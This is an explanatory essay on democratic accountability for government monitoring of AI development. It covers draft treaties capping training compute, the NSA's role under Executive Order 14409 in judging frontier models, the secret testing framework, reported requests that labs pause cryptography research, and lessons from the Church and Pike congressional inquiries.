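# Democratic accountability for state monitoring of AI development

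## Why intelligence services would police limits on AI, and what they would watch

A government that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) needs a way to find out who is breaking the limit. Much of that work would probably fall to intelligence services, the state bodies that gather information secretly, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Democratic accountability for this monitoring means that the services have to explain their conduct to an outside body that can find out the facts, judge the conduct and impose consequences. That is difficult to arrange for organisations that work in secret and have abused their powers. AI complicates this further because the services also want advanced models for their own operations.

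Most proposed limits apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists several possible rules. One would require developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it widely, and another would restrict models built for military purposes. The strictest would forbid further work on a model while it poses unmanageable security risks. All of these rules depend on verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

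### Proposals, so far

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may develop. The closest equivalents are recent understandings between the United States and China. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment would not limit AI development.

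Guardrails could in principle grow into a cap on development. But in Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Five days later, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring what cooperation on verification might be possible (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). Monitoring inside the United States has moved faster. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models have crossed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

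### A cap on computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with fifteen articles. The treaty includes specific numbers, which help show what a real limit on AI would require of intelligence services. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. They concede that the political will to adopt the treaty does not exist.

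Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead propose limiting compute, the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Countries would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training runs, which further train an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the relevant ceiling would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

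These thresholds are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in training. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

A second limit applies to hardware. Anyone with chips whose combined power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. The two limits fit together arithmetically. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so sixteen of them reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week but need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A cheat with sixteen chips would be waiting a long time. Larger clusters are much faster, and fortunately for the monitors they are also easier to find:

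| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling | Target date for registering such clusters | How easy to find, per Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

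Big data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. It needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that they can measure. These methods work poorly for a hundred chips in an office basement, so to find those the authorities would turn to sales records, informants and interviews with the technicians who install cooling equipment. Sales records will be incomplete, though. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

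A fixed compute ceiling would not work for long by itself either. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, sixteen H100s could do in 27 days what had previously taken them two years. The monitors would have to track ever smaller clusters, and eventually consumer computers. To avoid that, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Verifying such a ban means knowing what researchers are working on, so the monitors would have to watch people as well as machines.

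### Why hidden violations bring in the spies

Inspectors can handle a data centre that its owner has declared. The undeclared one is the reason to involve intelligence services.

Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint makes sense for a state only when it can be reasonably sure its rival is under restraint too. A suspicion of cheating can therefore wreck an agreement even if nobody is cheating. The Soviet Union did violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process, by running a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

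Arms-control treaties use the discreet term "national technical means" for much of what intelligence services contribute. The term covers a state's own tools for checking a treaty from outside, such as satellites and the interception of signals. In the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to use these means and not to interfere with the other's. Scher and colleagues borrow the term but extend it to cyber capabilities. A state concedes fairly little by promising not to interfere with a satellite overhead, but it would concede much more if the promise also covered foreign hackers inside its data centres. The draft protects only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", which leaves plenty of room for argument about which methods qualify.

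Under the draft, the treaty body would depend mainly on its members for key intelligence. Scher and colleagues decided against giving it a spy service of its own because an international body with enough intelligence capability to reassure the major powers would be unprecedented. They also think such a service is unnecessary, because if superintelligence threatens everyone, states already have strong reasons to look for it. They assume that states will spy, though the draft does not require it.

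Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence activities, all of which rely on how hard it is to keep a large workforce quiet. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, whereas the personnel layers could start soon. Of the six, intelligence has the particular advantage that it can work without the target's cooperation.

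They argue for national over international espionage in a single footnote, but the argument is fairly strong. Unlike international agencies, states have spent decades building these capabilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national services. Licensing an international agency to spy would also expose every member to a new intelligence threat, whereas members already live with national spying.

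Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without much of an intelligence service could rely on countries with stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to catch Chinese cheating, and China to catch American cheating, because each would be serving its own interests.

This works as long as the United States and China remain rivals. It offers a third country little protection if both find it convenient to ignore violations, or if one of them exaggerates what it has found. Baker and colleagues themselves count it as a disadvantage that outsiders would find intelligence hard to verify.

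It is also unclear how much the services would catch. Published contributor lists for leading models run from 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so projects of this size have many potential sources. But a state that wanted to cheat would pick a smaller group, vet its members and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues add that the number of people involved could fall as AI systems take over engineering work. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice a large secret project, but they are less hopeful about detecting a few researchers exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware.

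### From a suspicion to a response

Scher and colleagues propose inspecting aluminium smelters, because their power lines look much like those of a data centre. Suppose American analysts notice that a smelter in China is drawing far more power than its output can explain. Under the draft, the case could go roughly as follows.

The United States passes its information to a division of the treaty's technical body that collects intelligence from members. It can also raise its concern with China directly. China then has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain.

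If the explanation does not satisfy the Americans, they can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects of a violation. The request goes to an Executive Council, which can ask for more information, call for the inspection or drop the matter. Once the Council calls for an inspection, China must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The United States and China must both approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

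The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and it approves inspections by consensus, so China could veto the inspection of its own smelter and the United States could veto inspections of sites in Nevada. In a sister version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members and approves inspections by majority vote, so no state could block an inspection alone. Scher and colleagues chose the narrower council because they doubt that any agreement would survive without the consent of the two leading AI powers. They may well be right, but their choice makes intelligence more important, since a blocked inspection leaves each side with only what its own services have found.

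If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any party may also take Protective Actions alone, without the Council's recommendation, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, though outside emergencies it should try milder measures like sanctions first.

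So a secret assessment can lead to an air strike without any inspector visiting the site. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it need not publish its evidence. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and if the attacker is the United States or China, it has a seat on the Council.

### Who would come under watch at home

Each government would also have to prove that nobody within its own borders was breaking the rules, and this would account for most of the monitoring that ordinary people might notice.

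Monitoring would start with companies. Chip makers and distributors would hand over several years of sales records. Data-centre operators would accept inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and might have to declare what their chips were computing so that the treaty body could rerun the work and compare results. These declarations would also cover people and firms who rent computing power remotely, since the work is often theirs. A start-up with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a monitored facility and use them remotely.

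The search would also cover universities. Scher and colleagues note that the authorities could readily get data on academic purchases of AI hardware. By about day 100 the search would extend to start-ups and research organisations. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips in sting operations, and the authorities would monitor the repair trade for black-market hardware.

In each country, a domestic agency would maintain "awareness of and relationships with" researchers working near the forbidden topics, and penalise anyone who worked on the topics themselves. International monitoring could include interviews, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations and checks on where researchers are employed. The version on the book's website would also track researchers' "whereabouts". The number of people monitored would depend on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate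 that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences have 70,000 attendees. Another million or so people work for the most relevant hardware companies, although most of them have no crucial technical role.

Monitoring would also cover information about some people who have nothing to do with AI development. The treaty body's staff could examine the data used in any monitored training run, which might include health records and banking details. The draft calls for supervised access, logs and protection against copying.

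Baker and colleagues would monitor much less. They consider only computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months, partly to limit government overreach. Small projects would therefore escape monitoring, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous. The number of people a government watches thus depends largely on where the negotiators set the threshold.

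Scher and colleagues address the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the current path is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology ever built under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. They say little about how to restrain the monitors. They mention multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency as likely safeguards, but don't develop any of them. None of the fifteen articles provides for a court, a legislative committee or an inspector to review what the domestic agencies do.

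### Four tests of accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can find out the facts, judge them and impose consequences. Plenty of institutions claim to hold intelligence services to account in this sense. Four questions help to sort the ones that can from the ones that can't:

- Does the overseer have access to the facts, including the ones the agency would rather keep to itself?
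- Is it independent of the agency and of the officials who give the agency its orders?
- Can it stop the conduct it objects to, or only complain about it?
- Does it have a duty to inform the public?

A weak answer to one question tends to make good answers to the others less useful. A judge who can halt operations can halt only those she hears about. A committee may read every file and still change nothing if it can neither stop the agency nor tell voters what it has read.

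The treaty's own institutions would do badly on all four as overseers of the American and Chinese services, a job Scher and colleagues did not design them for. Access would depend on what each service chose to share. The Council's members are the governments that direct those services, and either government could block a decision against itself. The public would get a statement after a Protective Action, but no regular account of the surveillance that led up to it.

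National overseers would have to fill the gap, and the draft could make their work harder. To protect shared secrets, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from existing intelligence-sharing arrangements. These commonly include a "third party rule", which bars a service from passing on a partner's information without the partner's permission. Scher and colleagues note that the ban may extend even to oversight bodies. A committee in Washington investigating why the government had raided a laboratory might then need a foreign intelligence service's permission to read the file.

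## How the NSA came to judge American AI models

The director of the NSA has been responsible for judging AI models in the United States since June 2026, an arrangement that did not require a treaty. The NSA is an intelligence service that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. It is part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and its director is a general, Joshua Rudd.

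In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the arrangement to a single model, Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public for fear of misuse, and other developers soon had models with similar abilities. In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for American spy agencies to lack early access to such models, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

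### What the order sets up

The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and much of it is about defending computer networks. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director and the head of the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things.

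Section 3(a) covers the first, a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and the science adviser in the White House, the head of CISA, and others at the Department of War. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testers, has a say in the general design of the process but is not on that list.

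The order is not quite clear about what the director determines. Taken literally, the sentence refers to the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as also covering the verdict on each model (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and the order names nobody else to give one. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took the same passage to mean that the director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers (his office's *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

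The second thing to build was a voluntary framework, under section 3(b). A developer training a model that looks unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", on terms that protect the developer's secrets. It can also work with officials to choose these partners, which are outside organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

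Section 3(c) safeguards developers by stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, as Just Security, a legal-affairs site, points out, because it would have needed a statute and the order invokes none.

Section 3(c) only stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers they hold under other laws.

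### Which parts are voluntary

Developers can choose whether to submit an unreleased model, but section 3(a) does not require their consent for the NSA to assess and designate their models. The NSA can test any model it can obtain, including one already on sale. The developer has no right to see the result, since officials share assessments only "as appropriate". The order contains no appeal procedure, and under section 5(c) it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

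On paper, designating a model as covered does not harm its developer, because the order sets no penalty for it and the developer could still release the model the next day.

That freedom looked less secure after 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The company gradually restored access after negotiating with the administration.

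Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of launching it broadly as planned. It had shared the partners' names with officials. The administration approved the broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. It sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that considers declining a request. This seems right about the incentives, but the Anthropic and OpenAI cases differ. The Commerce Department used export-control powers to issue a compulsory order to Anthropic. That order shows that the government can force a model off the market, but not that an NSA designation can do the same. The GPT-5.6 launch looks more like licensing, since OpenAI asked for permission, waited and got it. Nobody has shown what would have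 happened if OpenAI had refused.

The Center also accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### The unpublished framework

The White House met its 60-day deadline for the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but on 3 August an official declined to say what the final version contained. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

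The next day, White House staff went through the document with companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration had no plans to publish it and would give details only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping the tests secret. An enemy could learn from the benchmark which hacking skills the government can detect. But the framework is supposed to contain the terms on which the government may use a company's unreleased model, along with rules on confidentiality and early access. Regulations ordinarily contain such provisions, and publishing most of them would hardly help a hacker.

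Members of Congress also had trouble getting answers. On 4 August, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to ask what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict (Sen. Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026; announced in Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

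In a letter dated 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged publication of the White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026; Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 6 October, when Democrats were again pressing the White House for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not say which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

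A lawsuit achieved more than the letters. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies over the framework, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The suit relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

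It is also unclear how much testing the framework has produced. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." He did not identify the companies in talks with the agency or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could range from using a model through a company's ordinary service to running a copy inside a government network. The NSA wants the models for its own work as well as for testing.

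Kosiba's "all" also goes beyond the framework, because the White House has told developers that the testing programme will exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can download these models too, but it won't get early access to them through the programme.

### A quieter civilian tester

Before the order, the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It had voluntary agreements with AI companies, tested models before release and published some of its findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

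A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Sen. Budd's office sent his letter about the report on 26 June. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers build on its findings.

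In November, the White House asked officials at the Commerce centre to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name.

This matters for accountability because CAISI, as a civilian body testing the same models, could have given outsiders published results to compare with the NSA's secret verdicts. If CAISI cannot publish, outsiders lose that comparison, even if its staff keep testing.

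Trump has given Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a larger part in AI policy by choosing him to lead what Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. Clayton now supervises the NSA while leading an effort that may depend on its work, which gives him a reason to defend that work.

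### Requests to pause research

The strongest claims about the NSA's role concern encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. VandeHei, who runs the news outlet Axios, reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He wrote that the administration had asked them to pause, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

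VandeHei was unsure whether all three companies had complied. The next day, Reuters gave more detail from two unnamed people in a report that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said all three had paused at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

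On 8 December, the NSA told Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). It described its work with the companies as collaboration against foreign spies targeting their models, research and staff. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented the response as a rebuttal of the reports about a pause. But in the words Lotz quotes, the agency neither confirms nor denies asking anyone to stop cryptographic research. An official could believe both that the NSA made the request and that it did not slow technology down, particularly if the aim was to keep the results from China. For now, the evidence for the pauses is fairly good, although it depends on anonymous sources.

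VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime. He also claims that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but he gives much weaker support for this second claim. He names no model, date or reason, and he attributes the rejections to the administration without specifying the NSA. He may partly mean Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since "pulled back" would fit what happened to them in June. If officials have also blocked models that the public has never heard of, that would be far more serious, and hard to reconcile with a framework that the White House calls voluntary. VandeHei approves of what he describes and calls it "smart, proactive thinking".

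The NSA may want to go further. Reuters' sources in the Geo News report said it was considering three rules and had shared its proposals with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.

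Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Executive Order 14409 would be a poor basis for them, since section 3 concerns the testing and release of models and disclaims any power to require permits. The first-look rule needs particular care because an agency that breaks codes would learn new ways of breaking them before the people who rely on those codes did.

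Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, saying that encryption was a special case because the state had such a strong interest in it, and that deciding who sees what, and when, was properly the government's job. Others thought the restrictions would defeat their own purpose. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and other independent experts also argued that controls would harm national security.

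The pauses have already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Security clearances would add another difficulty, because American AI companies employ many foreign experts. The government could classify some cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it.

### Is the NSA the right judge?

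The usual argument for the NSA is that nobody else in government can do the job. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. He is probably right about the encryption crisis, because the agency has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and some of the best code-breaking tools anywhere. But he overstates the case on testing, since CAISI was testing leading models before the order existed. Still, NSA staff know from practice what a serious attack on a foreign network involves, and a civilian tester would struggle to match that experience.

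Secrecy about the benchmark also has a real justification. Hickok (2026), one of the order's sharper critics, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

Hickok objects that the order provides nothing to make up for the secrecy. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. She also thought freedom-of-information requests would be useless. The 132 pages released in September suggest she was only slightly too pessimistic.

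The comparison with drugs is imperfect because publishing the criteria for judging AI models could help someone carry out an attack. But the NSA could still report how many models it had assessed, how many it had designated and how long each review took, without revealing any of its tests. These figures would show whether a voluntary programme was turning into a general checkpoint, though they would not prove that the NSA's judgments were sound.

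The Federation of American Scientists raises the separate problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. Suppose the threshold is too low and the NSA designates models that no competent hacker would need. The developers might suspect a mistake but may never see the test, and the officials who could see it are the ones who wrote it. Nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch the error.

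Bad faith would be equally hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. It also imagines a president who delays one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but it argues that both would be easy to hide without public rules.

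If companies halt research when the NSA asks, the agency has considerable influence even without the legal power to block anything. Defenders can point to that lack of legal power, but their argument is weaker now than it was in early June. The lack of a formal power may even reduce accountability, because a formal power would need a statute, and Congress could attach conditions to it.

### Outside assessors

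The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the secret benchmark but handing assessment to federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government. These include the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department would designate suitable centres to assess models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud-computing services for its own use.

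A separate part of the proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. This would be the easier half to adopt, because it exposes no secrets about hacking and would make favouritism more visible.

The Federation considers the cost of an extra assessor manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder constraint. The government gets a model for at most 30 days, so a second team would have to work alongside the NSA, finish very quickly or persuade developers to accept a longer wait, which those racing competitors would not welcome.

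The centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. But they depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies running the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but they would also make it awkward to tell an important client that its test was bad. The arrangement would probably catch honest technical errors, but it would offer less protection against a determined effort to misuse the system.

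### Who could check the NSA's judgment

The order appoints no oversight body. The candidates that exist or that reformers have proposed do unevenly on the four tests of accountability:

| Possible overseer | Access to the facts | Independence | Power to stop the conduct | Duty to inform the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials whom the NSA director consults | Probably good | Poor, as they serve the same president | They can advise, but the director decides | None in the order |
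| Senators who write letters | Poor so far | Good | None by letter alone | No formal duty, though they can publish unclassified replies |
| A court hearing the records lawsuit | Limited to the records in dispute | Good | It can order disclosure but not undo a designation in that case | It normally gives its rulings in public |
| Research centres under the Federation's proposal | Good | Good towards developers, weaker towards the Defense Department | None, as federal agencies keep the final decision | None for the classified results |

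Congress as a whole has stronger tools than letters, including control of the NSA's budget, but the order does nothing to prompt their use.

Most of these checks would not cover informal requests anyway. If a company pauses its research because the NSA asked, it has not received an order, so there may be no decision for a court to review. If its chief executive agrees with the request, the company has little reason to publicise it. According to the account given to Reuters, Anthropic's pause began in October. The public heard about it around the start of December because people spoke anonymously to reporters.

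## Legislative committees, budgets and expiring powers

Executive Order 14409 gives Congress no part in judging AI models, but Congress has had permanent committees to oversee the NSA since the 1970s. Their members can read secret files and vote on the agency's budget. Congress has also put expiry dates on some surveillance powers, so the agencies have to ask Congress to renew them. These tools have sometimes worked well, though mostly after newspaper revelations.

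### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of supervising officials in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems themselves by picking some of an agency's activities, reading the files and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups ways to examine an agency's decisions and complain, and they act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols take up a lot of time on conduct that nobody minds, while legislators who answer complaints earn voters' gratitude.

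Alarms, or complaints from the people affected, work well for farm subsidies because farmers notice a missing payment. Someone whose emails the NSA has read usually doesn't know it. An AI company knows when officials have delayed its model, but it may not complain because it wants to stay on good terms with them. When monitoring is secret, legislators therefore have to rely on patrols, or their own routine inspections, which are expensive and win them few votes because they can't tell voters what they found.

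### The Church Committee

The most successful congressional investigation of American intelligence followed a newspaper story. In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been collecting information on Americans' political activities. Five weeks later, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a temporary investigating committee. Frank Church, a Democrat, chaired it, and John Tower, a Republican, was his deputy.

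The Church Committee could compel testimony. When President Ford's advisers proposed that the CIA's director, William Colby, give only a general briefing, the committee could insist on more, and Colby testified. It also had enough staff to use its access. According to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history, 150 staff went through more than 100,000 documents and the committee interviewed 800 people. It held 250 closed hearings and 21 public ones.

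The committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had opened and photographed more than 215,000 pieces of mail, and the FBI had infiltrated civil-rights groups. The NSA had been getting telegrams from the main telecommunications companies since 1945, and its files held the names of three of the committee's eleven members, including Church.

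President Ford objected to making the telegram programme public and asked the Senate to withhold the report on assassinations. Both came out anyway. Cooperation between the two parties helped. Church's fellow Democrats criticised him for conceding too much to the Republicans, but all 14 reports had bipartisan support, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

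The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so a year later. In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get court approval for much of its spying inside the United States. President Ford had issued an executive order banning assassinations, but Senator Church thought that was too weak because any later president could change the order with another one. A later president could change Executive Order 14409 in the same way.

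By the four tests of accountability, the Church Committee did about as well as any overseer of intelligence ever has. But it began its work only after the telegram programme had run for some three decades, and at a time when Watergate had left the presidency unusually weak. Even then, the committee kept six of its seven case studies of covert operations secret at the CIA's request. Its archive became eligible for release only in October 2026. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee tells the CIA to give those records priority for declassification and suggests using AI to speed up the work.

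### The report the House suppressed

The House ran its own inquiry under Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York. Pike spent less time on scandals and more on what intelligence cost and whether it was any good. He wanted to know, for instance, why the agencies had failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

Pike soon fell out with the administration over who could declassify documents. In September 1975, his committee published a passage about the war that included four words the administration wanted kept secret. Ford cut off the committee's access to classified material, then restored it under a deal that gave the president the final say on publication. In January 1976, the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's final report unless the president cleared it. The journalist Daniel Schorr got a copy, and the *Village Voice* printed much of it the next month. The House ethics committee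 investigated the leak but did not find out who had given Schorr the report.

Pike had plenty of independence and, for most of his inquiry, good access, but his own colleagues stopped him from informing the public. That is a pity, because a legislature would need to ask the same questions about the NSA's testing of AI. A bad benchmark attracts less press attention than abuse does, but a secret test that measures the wrong thing could do a lot of damage without anybody breaking the law.

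### What the permanent committees can do

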